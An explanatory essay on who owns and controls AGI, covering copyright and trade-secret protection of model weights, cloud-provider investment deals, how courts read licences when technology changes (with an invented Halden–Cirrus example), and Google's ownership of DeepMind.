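# Who should own AGI: commercial partners, nonprofits and the public

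## What it means to own, license and control an AI system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. Companies that aim to build it include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, a laboratory that Google owns. The work costs far more than a young company earns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected models in 2025 and 2026 to cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

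Developers have therefore turned to larger companies that own data centres. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. It adds up the public figures to January 2025: Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. In return, such partners usually ask for some mixture of shares, a portion of sales and permission to use the technology. People disagree about whether a commercial partner, a nonprofit or the public should hold the rights to AGI itself.

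### The parts of an AI system

Physically, a trained model is little more than two files. *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, an article on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, describes a simple run file, which sets out how the model works, and a much larger file of weights, the numbers fixed in training that make the model behave as it does. An AI system also includes the code that trained the model, the code that runs it (running a model is called "inference"), the methods the developer worked out, the training data, and the products and brand that customers see.

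Intellectual property (IP) is the set of legal rights over intangible things like these, and no single right covers the whole system. Copyright stops others from copying an original expression, such as a text or a program, but not from using the idea behind it. A patent gives its holder a monopoly over an invention for a limited time in exchange for publishing how it works. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and the law offers a remedy against people who take or leak it improperly. A trade mark protects a name or logo. Contracts fill gaps between these rights but bind only the parties who agreed to them.

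Lawyers at the firm Sidley Austin, writing in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), match each part of an AI system to the US rights that might cover it. In outline:

| Part | Main protection in the US | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trade secret and contract | Good while the file stays secret; copyright is unlikely |
| Architecture (the overall design of the model) | Trade secret, sometimes a patent | Copyright covers a written description, but not the design |
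| Training and inference code | Copyright and trade secret | Firm against copying; rivals may write their own code that does the same job |
| Methods, including knowledge of what fails | Trade secret, sometimes a patent | No help against a rival who discovers the same thing |
| Training data | Trade secret and contract | Thin; the developer often does not own the underlying works |
| Products and brand | Copyright in the software, trade marks in the names | Firm |

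Developers have the firmest rights over the parts of an AI system that matter least. A competitor trying to match a leading developer would have little use for its logo and could write or download other software to run a model, but would want its weights and methods. Patents do little to protect these, because US patent law doesn't cover a bare set of numbers, and a developer who patents a training method has to disclose it publicly.

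### Can anyone own the weights?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, argue that copyright probably does not cover a model's weights. One reason is that US copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office refuses to register material when a machine determined its expressive content. The Office compares a person who prompts an AI model to a client who tells a commissioned artist what they want but does not decide how the picture looks. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training, where developers choose the data and the method but an algorithm sets the billions of individual values. Their other reason is that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

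Copyright does protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, although nobody writes it by hand either. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code because object code is a mechanical translation of a program that a person wrote, and weights have no human-written original.

A developer could also claim copyright in the weights by arguing that its training data is a creative compilation, which the weights encode. But US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents with some creativity, and scraping everything available from the internet is unlikely to qualify. The argument would also help authors who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their books. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that if weights are a compressed version of protected works, the rights in those works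 extend to the weights. On that view, novelists whose books were used for training may well have a claim on the weights. The paper leaves open whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make the trainers authors.

As of mid-2026, according to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights. European law has a separate right that protects investment in databases, and lawyers there debate whether it covers weights. The US has no equivalent right.

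The remaining option is secrecy. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, suggests in *Developing and protecting AI systems* that a company could protect weights as confidential information and may have legal remedies if a hacker or disloyal employee leaks them. This protection has no registration fee or expiry date, but it does not stop a rival from independently building an equally good model, and a company that is careless with its secrets can lose the protection.

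A model is hard to withdraw once copies are circulating. When unofficial copies of Meta's Llama model appeared online in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices under US copyright law. Henderson and Lemley report that it eventually gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

Owning an AI system also does not guarantee ownership of what it produces, and this gap will widen as the systems improve. US law does not recognise an AI as an author or inventor, so a text that a model writes by itself has no copyright owner, and an invention that it conceives by itself may have no valid inventor. Anyone could lawfully copy an AGI's unaided output once it was public, even if the AGI itself had an owner. The same rule would apply to the developer's own software, the one part of the stack with firm copyright protection. That protection would weaken if AI systems wrote most of the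 code for the next model.

### Owning the technology, licensing it, holding shares, having votes

Discussions of "who owns" an AI company tend to run together four different positions. An invented company shows how they come apart.

Suppose Halden Ltd builds AI models. Halden itself, as a legal person, owns the code, the trade secrets and whatever rights exist in the weights. Cirrus, a large cloud company, has a licence (permission to use something another party owns) to run Halden's models in its own products. A group of investment funds holds nearly all the shares and will therefore receive most of the profits. The Halden Foundation, a nonprofit, holds a small special class of shares that lets it appoint and dismiss the board.

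A nonprofit has no owners entitled to its profits and must spend its money on a stated purpose. Halden might also be a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

The funds own shares in Halden, but they do not own its technology and cannot take a copy of the weights. Cirrus can use the technology every day without owning any of Halden. The foundation may earn almost nothing and still control the company by deciding who runs it. Control is the power to decide what a company or system does, and it usually means the power to choose the managers. Fagan (2026) explains in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that corporate law encourages owners to delegate business decisions to managers, who can adapt when something unexpected happens.

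Suppose Halden trains a new model, and the board judges it too dangerous to sell. The investment funds would lose income, but they lack the votes to replace the board. Cirrus, however, may be entitled to launch the model anyway if its licence covers every model Halden completes and obliges Halden to hand over the weights. The foundation controls the company but not every use of its models, so a nonprofit that wants to govern AGI needs to read its partner's licence as carefully as its own voting rights.

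In practice, influence over a company can come from sources other than votes. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) distinguishes three levels of control: a controlling interest, such as a majority of votes; de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy in practice; and material influence, the ability to affect that policy without determining it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), published in redacted form, applied this scale to the partnership as it stood in March 2025, before the two companies renegotiated it. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest investor, with over $13 billion committed. It also had an exclusive licence and a major role in supplying computing power, but no right to appoint directors.

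The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control it. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019, while OpenAI at first told the regulator that Microsoft had none. The CMA acknowledged that no clear line separates influence from control. A developer that cannot train its next model without one supplier's computers has a reason to listen to that supplier, regardless of who appoints the board.

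The FTC staff, who could demand non-public documents, likewise found that the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google had separate terms for equity, revenue, consultation and control rights, and access to IP, and that these terms varied by deal. So a reader who knows only that Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic knows very little about what Amazon may do with Anthropic's models.

### What a licence grants

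Under a non-exclusive licence, Halden may grant the same permission to Cirrus's competitors. Under an exclusive licence, only Cirrus may use the technology, though owners often reserve some rights for themselves. For example, the CMA described the licence Microsoft held in early 2025 as exclusive, except that OpenAI kept identical rights and certain IP, including some relating to AGI, was not covered.

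Most of the bargaining is about the licence's limits, including its term (how long it lasts) and its field of use (what the licensee may do with the technology). For example, Cirrus might be allowed to put Halden's models into office software but not to sell them to hospitals. A revenue share is a fixed percentage of one company's sales, paid to the other. If Halden owes Cirrus 15 percent and sells $500 million of services, it pays $75 million, even if it makes a loss that year. The parties set the lengths of the licence and the revenue share separately, so either can end first.

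The hardest limit to write in an AI licence is the list of models. Chambers advises companies that license content for AI training to specify which models the licence covers, including fine-tuned versions, distilled versions (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) and successors. A licence to the models themselves needs the same care. The wording "Halden's models and any improvements to them" plainly covers a better version of this year's system, but it is much less clear whether it covers a system built five years later that works on different principles. Courts have had to decide similar questions about films, music and software when the technology changed after the parties signed.

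Access to methods also matters, because a licensee who receives the weights and also learns how Halden trained the model may be able to build the next one, even after the licence has ended.

### Why the copy matters more than the right on paper

A software licence is ordinarily backed by copyright. Using the software without permission would infringe that copyright, so the owner can sue anyone who breaks a condition of the licence, as well as strangers who never signed one. If copyright does not cover weights, Cirrus has mainly bought a promise from Halden and delivery of a file. Halden could still sue Cirrus for breach of contract, or a thief over a trade secret, but it could not sue either for copyright infringement.

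It is hard to take back a model once a licensee has its weights. Most customers use a commercial model through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers, and the company running the model can quickly cut off their access. A licensee with its own copy of the weights can modify the model and keep serving its customers during a dispute, leaving the owner to go to court. US courts do not simply presume that a breach causes irreparable harm, which the owner must show to obtain an injunction, and Chambers describes court orders to delete a model as exceptional.

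Two things limit this advantage. A copy of the weights is useless without the computers to run it, which is one reason a cloud company gains more from holding one than a pension fund would. At the current pace of development, a copy also goes out of date quickly unless the licence entitles the holder to the next version.

Rights on paper still matter. Meta was chasing anonymous strangers with no assets worth pursuing, whereas a listed company that signed a contract is easy to find, can pay damages, and has other customers who would notice if it kept technology it had agreed to return. A contract between two such companies probably holds most of the time, but problems arise when they disagree about what it means.

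### AGI as a term in a contract

The most frequently cited definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much of this wording is open to argument. OpenAI did not specify whether the systems must outperform average workers or the best in each field, or whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn.

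Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which work is measured. Suppose office work makes up half of all wages, and an AI system outperforms people at 80 percent of it but at none of the other work. The system then covers 40 percent of all paid work and is not AGI. If only office work counts, it covers 80 percent and easily qualifies.

OpenAI's leaders have also varied their wording of the definition. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous" ones, which is a lower bar if taken literally. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or economic value. In 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles, which the German technology site heise, in *OpenAI redefines its mission*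 (2026), interpreted as less concerned with a future AGI and more with the present.

This matters mostly when money depends on it. If Cirrus's licence covers all of Halden's models "until AGI", Halden gains by declaring AGI early, because it would get its technology back, and Cirrus gains by denying that AGI has arrived for as long as possible. Both could cite the same test results as evidence. US copyright and patent statutes do not define artificial intelligence, so a court would have little to rely on besides the contract. Chambers notes that the parties' own definitions carry significant weight in such disputes.

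The parties can try to agree in advance on how to decide whether a system is AGI, but each method has a drawback. They can leave the decision to Halden's board, which belongs to one of the two interested sides. They can appoint a panel of experts, and then argue about who sits on it. Or they can replace the concept with something measurable, as Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly did with a profit figure. But a very profitable chatbot need not be AGI, and a laboratory could build AGI and earn nothing from it for years. If they do none of these things, a judge has to work out what the two companies meant by "AGI" years earlier, before the technology existed.

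## How courts read a licence when the technology changes

Film studios, music publishers and authors signed contracts before home video or e-books existed, and later sued each other over who could sell the new products. Judges usually decided these cases on the exact words of the contract, so the lawyers who draft an AI licence have much influence over whether it covers a system that nobody has built yet.

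### Drafting for technology that does not exist

The simplest licence lists what it covers, such as one patent by its number or one program by its version. *License Grant and Scope*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press textbook, illustrates the risk of such a licence with a 1987 ruling about spinning machines. Schubert, a manufacturer, had paid Murata for a licence under its patent. Another company, Suessen, sued Schubert under a different patent on similar technology. Suessen then bought Murata's patent and agreed to honour Schubert's licence. Schubert argued that it had paid for the right to build the machine. The appeals court disagreed, because a patent licence is only a promise by the owner not to sue, and Murata could not make that promise about a patent it had never owned.

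Software companies more often license a product than a list of rights. A PC maker licensed to install Windows may not write an improved version, but a company licensed under an amplifier patent may design any amplifier it likes. In AI, a licence to run a model resembles the Windows licence, while a licence to the methods behind the model resembles the patent licence.

A drafter who wants a licence to cover later technology can describe a whole category, such as every patent on a bread slicer that the licensor controls. Adding "at any time during the Term" includes patents that the licensor acquires later, while "prior to the Effective Date" excludes them. The parties can also set a cut-off date and exclude any later invention, which makes sense if the licensee pays a lump sum for what exists today.

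The licence also has to specify whose technology it covers. If it covers only what Halden (the invented developer from the previous section) owns itself, Halden could avoid it by building its next model in a sister company. Including "affiliates", meaning companies under common control, prevents this. But Cirrus, the cloud company with the licence, might then also claim the models of a larger AI company that buys Halden.

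Many licences promise "improvements", a word with no single legal meaning. It could mean anything that does the same job better, anything derived from the original, or only new versions that would infringe the original patent. The last definition is the most precise, but it is little use for model weights, which may have no patent or copyright to infringe.

Owners can stop a licence from expanding with the technology in several ways. They can exclude named technology, as OpenAI did when it kept some IP relating to AGI out of Microsoft's licence. They can set a date on which the licence ends, however the technology has developed. Or they can restrict the field of use. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer licensed to sell amplifiers for amateur radio infringed the patent by selling them for cinema projectors.

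A field of use can become much more valuable without any change in its wording. If Cirrus may use Halden's models only in office software, that right is worth far more if the models can do most office jobs than if they just correct spelling.

### Videocassettes, Stravinsky and e-books

In 1969 Herbert Cohen licensed a film company to use his song "Merry-Go-Round" in the film *Medium Cool*. The company could record the song "in any manner, medium, form or language" and show the film in cinemas and "by means of television". Cohen reserved every right he had not granted. Paramount later took over the licence, sold about 2,725 videocassettes of the film for roughly $69,000, and argued that the licence covered them because people watch videocassettes on a television.

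The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Cohen in *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures Corp* (1988). Judge Hug's opinion distinguished a broadcast, where a network chooses what to show, from a cassette, which the viewer can play at any time. His main reason was that home video recorders did not exist in 1969. Cohen could not have expected the public to have nearly unlimited access to the film, and the film company could not have bargained or paid for that right. Hug also relied on the purpose of copyright law, which is to reward authors. He found that two earlier cases won by studios were different because those contracts covered methods "now or hereafter known" or used similar words.

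Ten years later the Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a different approach. In 1939 Disney had paid the composer Igor Stravinsky $6,000 for the right to use *The Rite of Spring* in one film, which became *Fantasia*. Disney could record the music "in any manner, medium, or form", provided that cinemas showing the film held licences from a performing rights society such as ASCAP. Casebriefs' summary, *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. The Walt Disney Company*, puts the gross revenue from the video release of *Fantasia* at more than $360 million. Boosey & Hawkes, which had acquired Stravinsky's copyright, sued over video sales in countries outside the United States where the music was still in copyright.

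The trial judge thought the licence's words were broad enough to cover video but held that the condition about cinemas ruled out direct sales to consumers. The appeals court agreed that the words were broad enough. According to *Fantasia* on Film Suits, an archive of lawsuits about films, it vacated the judgment against Disney but found the condition about cinemas ambiguous and left its meaning for a trial.

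The court considered it impossible to establish what Stravinsky and Disney had intended "many years after formation of the contract" (quoted in IP in Brief's *Old Wine in New Bottles*, 2010). Judge Leval, who wrote the opinion, instead asked which reading of the words was more reasonable. If the words reasonably cover the new use, the party that wants an exception should have negotiated for one.

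Three years later, a New York trial judge applied the same rule and the licensee, Random House, lost. Rosetta Books, a start-up, began selling e-books of eight novels by William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker in February 2001, and Random House sued the next day. In contracts dating from 1961 to 1982, the novelists had granted Random House or its predecessor the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form".

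In *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC* (2001), Judge Stein denied Random House a preliminary injunction that would have stopped Rosetta's e-book sales until a trial. He noted that the contracts granted book club, reprint and Braille editions separately, which would have been pointless if "book form" meant every kind of book. The authors had also crossed out parts of the publisher's standard form, and the publishing trade understood the phrase as a limited grant. Some contracts covered copying methods "now in use or hereafter developed", but only in a clause about photocopying, so Stein applied those words only to new kinds of photocopying.

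He also held that an e-book is a different medium from a printed book, since it needs software and lets readers search and annotate the text, whereas a film on cassette is still a film. This distinction is probably the most debatable part of the opinion. *Random House v. Rosetta Books*, an article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that online publishers sold e-books simply as "books". The Second Circuit upheld Stein's order in 2002 without deciding who would win at trial, and the parties settled.

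### The competing rules, applied to AI

In the Ninth Circuit, the owner keeps the right to any use that nobody knew about at signing, unless the licence has broad language about future technology. The Second Circuit starts from the ordinary meaning of the words and favours neither side. The courts also disagree about clauses that reserve all other rights to the owner. Judge Hug treated the clause in Cohen's licence as a reason to exclude videocassettes, while Judge Stein, following the Second Circuit, held that such a clause has no effect unless it expressly covers the new use.

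Both approaches have practical justifications. Hug did not want the licensee to collect a windfall it had never paid for. In an earlier case about showing a 1930s film on television, Judge Friendly of the Second Circuit worried that a deadlock between owner and licensee might keep a work off the new medium. This happened with home video: around the time of the Cohen decision, the Los Angeles Times' *Video Rights Ruling a Thorn for Hollywood* reported that disputes or refusals had kept dozens of films, including *Bringing Up Baby*, off cassette. Stein replied that publishers were no longer more likely than start-ups to develop new technology. The same objection applies to AI, where the developer and its partner can both bring a new model to market.

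The Second Circuit's rule would be easier to apply to an AI model, because it relies on ordinary contract interpretation and doesn't require the licensed material to be copyrighted. The Ninth Circuit's rule rests partly on the aims of copyright law, and a judge might reasonably doubt that those aims are relevant to model weights, which may not be protected by copyright. But OpenAI and Anthropic are in California, and Microsoft and Amazon are in Washington State, both in the Ninth Circuit. Their contracts could choose another state's law, though, and a dispute might go to a state court or a private arbitrator.

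Foreseeability matters under both rules. Hug emphasised that nobody could have bargained over home video in 1969, and the Second Circuit qualified its rule, saying it applied at least where the parties could have foreseen the new use. Two companies that sign a licence with AGI in mind can hardly claim later that they never thought of it. But they may not have foreseen a particular route to it, such as models that design their successors.

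### Rights in an invention nobody has made yet

A contract can transfer or license an invention before anyone has made it, but small differences in wording can decide who gets it. In 1988 Mark Holodniy, a researcher at Stanford University, signed a form in which he would "agree to assign" his inventions to the university. He later worked for some months at Cetus, a biotechnology company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. Cetus had him sign a visitor's form with the words "do hereby assign". He helped develop a test that measures the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, and Stanford patented it. Roche bought the relevant part of Cetus and sold test kits, and Stanford sued Roche.

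The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled in 2009 that Stanford held only a promise of a future transfer, while Cetus held a present transfer of future inventions. Cetus's transfer took effect as soon as the invention existed, so Holodniy had nothing left to give Stanford. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that a federal law on publicly funded research did not automatically give Stanford ownership. The Court left the Federal Circuit's ruling on the two forms of transfer in place without reviewing it, and three of the nine justices expressed doubts about that ruling or joined an opinion that did.

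The same thing could happen to a commercial partner. Suppose Halden promises that it "will grant" Cirrus a licence to future models, and later signs a contract that "hereby grants" a rival exclusive rights in them. Once the new model exists, the rival might hold the rights, and Cirrus could only sue Halden for breaking its promise. But the Federal Circuit's rule concerns patents, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply it to weights that Halden protects mainly by keeping them secret.

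Clauses on future inventions also tend to identify the inventors. The textbook's sample wording covers discoveries made by a Dr Jekyll and the rest of his laboratory. If an AI system devised a new training method largely by itself, it would be unclear whether a clause about staff inventions covered it.

### Paying after a patent expires

Patent law limits royalties that continue after a patent expires. In *Brulotte v. Thys* (1964), a company had sold hop-picking machines to farmers and kept charging them yearly royalties after its patents expired. The Supreme Court held that it could not collect the later royalties. *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015) concerned a toy that shoots foam string from the wearer's palm, like Spider-Man's webs. Marvel had bought Stephen Kimble's patent for about $500,000 plus 3 percent of sales, with no end date, and wanted to stop paying when the patent expired. By six votes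 to three, the Court declined to overrule *Brulotte*, so Marvel could stop.

The limit is easy to work around. The justices in *Kimble* noted that a buyer may spread payment for earlier use over later years, and that royalties may continue if they are for something other than the patent, such as a trade secret. For this reason, lawyers often add "know-how", practical knowledge that need not be secret or patentable, to a patent licence. The Cambridge chapter cites a study of over 1,400 publicly filed patent licences and assignments, 56 percent of which included know-how.

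The rule therefore has little effect on a revenue share between a cloud company and an AI developer, which would rest mostly on secrets, services and money already invested. Payments that don't depend on a patent can last a very long time. In 1959 a New York federal court held that the maker of Listerine still owed royalties under agreements from the 1880s, although the mouthwash's formula had long been public.

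### When the licensor goes bankrupt

A bankrupt company can reject contracts it no longer wants to perform. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt owner of a metal-coating process use this power to end a licensee's right to the technology. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets the licensee either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its rights, including any exclusivity, for the rest of the term. A licensee that keeps its rights must keep paying royalties and cannot deduct its losses from them.

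The section covers patents, copyrights and trade secrets, but not trade marks, which the Supreme Court dealt with separately in 2019. Model weights are probably covered as trade secrets while they remain secret. If they leaked and lost that status, the licensee would have a weaker case for protection, though it might no longer need permission to use them.

Section 365(n) preserves the licensee's rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy. The licensee can keep using what it has, and can ask for a copy of the technology if the contract provides for one. It cannot force the bankrupt company to support the product or develop the next version. Cirrus could keep using the model it already runs, but a right to every future model would be worth little if the company stopped training them.

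### A worked example: Model A and Model B

Suppose Halden has licensed Model A to Cirrus and delivered the weights. Halden then builds Model B with a new architecture and new training methods. Model A wrote much of the code and proposed many of the experiments, and 20 percent of Model B's training data is Model A's output.

If the licence covers "Model A, version 1.0", Cirrus holds Model A and has no claim to Model B, even though Model A was used to build it. Schubert's payment for one patent likewise gave it no protection from another. Whether Cirrus may build its own successor from the weights it has depends on whether the licence allows it to modify them or train other models on their outputs. A ban in the contract would probably be Halden's main protection.

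If the licence covers "Model A and improvements" without defining improvements, it is uncertain whether it covers Model B. Cirrus would argue that Model B is an improvement because it does the same job better and learned partly from Model A. It would add that "improvements" plainly refers to later technology, so under the Second Circuit's rule Halden should have negotiated an exception. Halden would answer that nothing in Model A's file survives in Model B, and that new methods make it a separate product, as Stein thought an e-book was. It would also argue that Cirrus never paid for anything so valuable. A court that found the word ambiguous would look at evidence outside the contract, such as drafts, emails and how the industry uses the word, though AI is so new that it has little settled usage.

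Copyright's concept of a derivative work does not help much here, because it requires an earlier protected work. Model A's weights may have no copyright, and its unaided outputs have none. The parties could write their own test instead, such as "any model trained on outputs of Model A". That would clearly include Model B, but it would also include a model that got a thousandth of its training data from Model A. Halden would want a threshold, but a percentage is a poor one, because a small set of worked solutions from Model A might teach Model B more than a far larger quantity of ordinary text. Model A's contribution to the code and the experiments would be harder still to measure.

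If the licence covers "all models that Halden and its affiliates develop before 30 June 2030", Cirrus has a strong claim to Model B, even if that model isn't derived from an earlier one. The parties would instead dispute whether Halden "developed" it in time. If Halden started the training run in March 2030 and finished in September, both sides could make a case, and Halden would have a reason to finish after the deadline. Cirrus would also need the licence to contain a present grant, oblige Halden to deliver the weights, and not exclude Model B. Even this wording, the broadest of the three, would leave the parties arguing over whether Model B is AGI if the licence excludes AGI.

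## Google's ownership of DeepMind

A large company can avoid arguments about what a licence covers by buying the whole developer, as Google did with DeepMind in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the London company in 2010 to build AGI. The founders reportedly attached conditions to the sale, and later spent years asking Google for a separate legal status for DeepMind, which Google refused in 2021. Google has not published the contract, so most of what outsiders know about the conditions comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

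### The purchase and its conditions

Google confirmed the purchase, and press reports put the price at around $500 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported at the time that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal. In January 2016, DeepMind announced that its AlphaGo program had beaten a strong human player at the board game Go, and a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis about the ethics board. He replied that DeepMind had convened it, that it was "progressing very well" and that its discussions were confidential. The newspaper had repeatedly asked both companies about the board, and his reply was the only on-the-record answer it received.

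A 2019 profile of DeepMind in 1843, a magazine from The Economist, described the board's powers. According to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, which summarises the profile, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's IP, and it gave the ethics board, rather than Google, sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The magazine relied on one person familiar with the transaction, and all three founders were rumoured to be on the board.

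The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes the board as owning any AGI, which is a stronger right than control. A board with control could stop Google from releasing a system, but Google would still own the code and the weights, so the board could not take the system to another company as an owner could. Control seems the more plausible reading, because a committee inside a company cannot normally own property.

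Either right would have been hard to enforce because Google owned DeepMind and could ordinarily replace the directors who would decide whether to sue Google. The founders could have guarded against this by signing the agreement personally or by giving an outside body the power to enforce it, but neither appears in the published accounts.

The agreement also gave DeepMind little protection for anything short of AGI. In 2016 DeepMind started a health division, which built a hospital app called Streams. Fortune (2019) reported that in late 2018 Google moved the Streams team into a new division, Google Health, shelved the DeepMind Health brand and removed Suleyman from running the unit day to day. Futurism, which also draws on the 1843 profile, adds that DeepMind had closed its contracts with hospitals only months earlier, that Google gave DeepMind and the hospitals little notice, and that DeepMind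 staff were angry.

Streams was clearly not AGI, so the ethics board's reported powers did not apply to it. They also would not apply to later products, however capable, until someone with the authority declared one of them to be AGI.

### The attempt to gain a separate legal status

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's senior managers had negotiated for years for an independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the report, which said the founders' ideas included "a legal structure used by nonprofit groups" because they thought a single corporate entity shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. The newspaper attributed this to people familiar with the plans. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge only that the company had "discussed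 and explored different structures within the Alphabet group". Alphabet is the holding company that Google created in 2015 as its parent.

Under a structure inside the Alphabet group, DeepMind might have had its own board and budget, but Alphabet would still have held the shares, and a shareholder with all the votes can usually change both the board and the budget. A British nonprofit, by contrast, is often a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders, only members who choose the directors but take no profits. Under that structure, Alphabet would have given up its claim to DeepMind's profits, and it would have had a say in running DeepMind only if it became a member or negotiated seats on the board. It would also have needed a licence to keep using the technology, and a licence that covers future systems is hard to draft.

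Control of a nonprofit DeepMind would have depended on who its members were. If they had been independent of Google, DeepMind could have refused to release a dangerous system even if releasing it would have made Google a lot of money. It could also have kept a promise about how people used its technology after Google's managers or strategy changed. But if the founders had chosen the members, control would have passed from one small group of unelected people to another. The 2014 ethics board had a similar weakness, since nobody outside the companies knew who sat on it.

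In late April 2021, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort to gain more independence from Google was over. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The Verge identifies the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. DeepMind said in a statement that it kept "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. In effect, Google offered money and day-to-day freedom but kept the legal power to withdraw either.

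Google reportedly told DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense after Google had spent so much on the company. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019 alone, more than Google reportedly paid to buy it. An independent DeepMind could also have withheld its best work from Google or offered it to competitors, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI key to Google's future, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021).

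Google could fairly describe the request as hold-up, in which a party that has already paid must accept worse terms. It had bought the company and covered its losses for seven years, and the founders now wanted it to give up ownership. But if the 2014 agreement kept AGI out of Google's hands, the founders could answer that Google had known this when it agreed the price, and that they were only asking for a structure that would make the original bargain enforceable. Which side was trying to change the deal depends on the text of the agreement, which has never been public.

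### What Google's ownership paid for

Google let Hassabis keep DeepMind's headquarters in London. According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, it also let him pursue more or less whatever he liked. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. In 2020 DeepMind presented a version of its AlphaFold program that could predict the three-dimensional structure of almost any protein in nature. Neither project had an obvious customer when DeepMind began it. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold.

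An owner that expects to keep all the eventual benefits has less reason to push for early products than a licensee whose rights end on a fixed date. Google's revenue from other businesses also meant that DeepMind did not have to find new investors every year or two. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do long-range research without worrying as much about revenue. Hassabis said at Davos that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about sources of income such as advertising. By then OpenAI, founded in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, was testing advertisements and projecting a $14 billion loss for 2026.

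But DeepMind's freedom had limits. The Verge mentions numerous reports that Google pressed it to commercialise its research, and DeepMind worked on the battery life of Android phones and on energy use in Google's data centres. What another owner would have done is also uncertain. Few investors in 2014 would have accepted losses on this scale for a decade, but investors and cloud companies have since put far larger sums into OpenAI and Anthropic without owning them outright. Google's record is therefore good evidence that a rich and patient backer helps basic research, but weaker evidence that the backer has to own the whole lab.

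### The merger with Google Brain

Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, which had developed inside the company. On 20 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two into Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race.

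Hassabis (2023) explained the merger to staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, saying that building more capable AI safely required greater speed, stronger collaboration and simpler decision-making. As head of the merged unit, he gained staff, computing power and a more direct role in Google's products. A new Scientific Board, with members from across the two organisations, would oversee the unit's research and set its priorities, but the announcement gave it no power over Google.

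The merger probably did more than the failed talks to end DeepMind's separateness. Before 2023, an agreement about "any AGI that DeepMind creates" at least referred to an identifiable group of people with their own models. Gemini, Google's current family of models, came from the merged unit. If Gemini's successor qualified as AGI, Google could argue that it was the joint work of DeepMind, Brain and the rest of the company, so the 2014 agreement did not cover it. The founders could reply that the agreement would be worthless if Google could escape it by reorganising its departments. Companies face the same problem when a licence names a developer but not its affiliates.

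### The limit on military use

The merger also complicates the other condition the founders reportedly obtained, a limit on military use, though the evidence for this condition is thin. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 commentary, asserts that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that Google would not allow uses such as autonomous weapons. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google made a broader public commitment in its AI Principles not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025.

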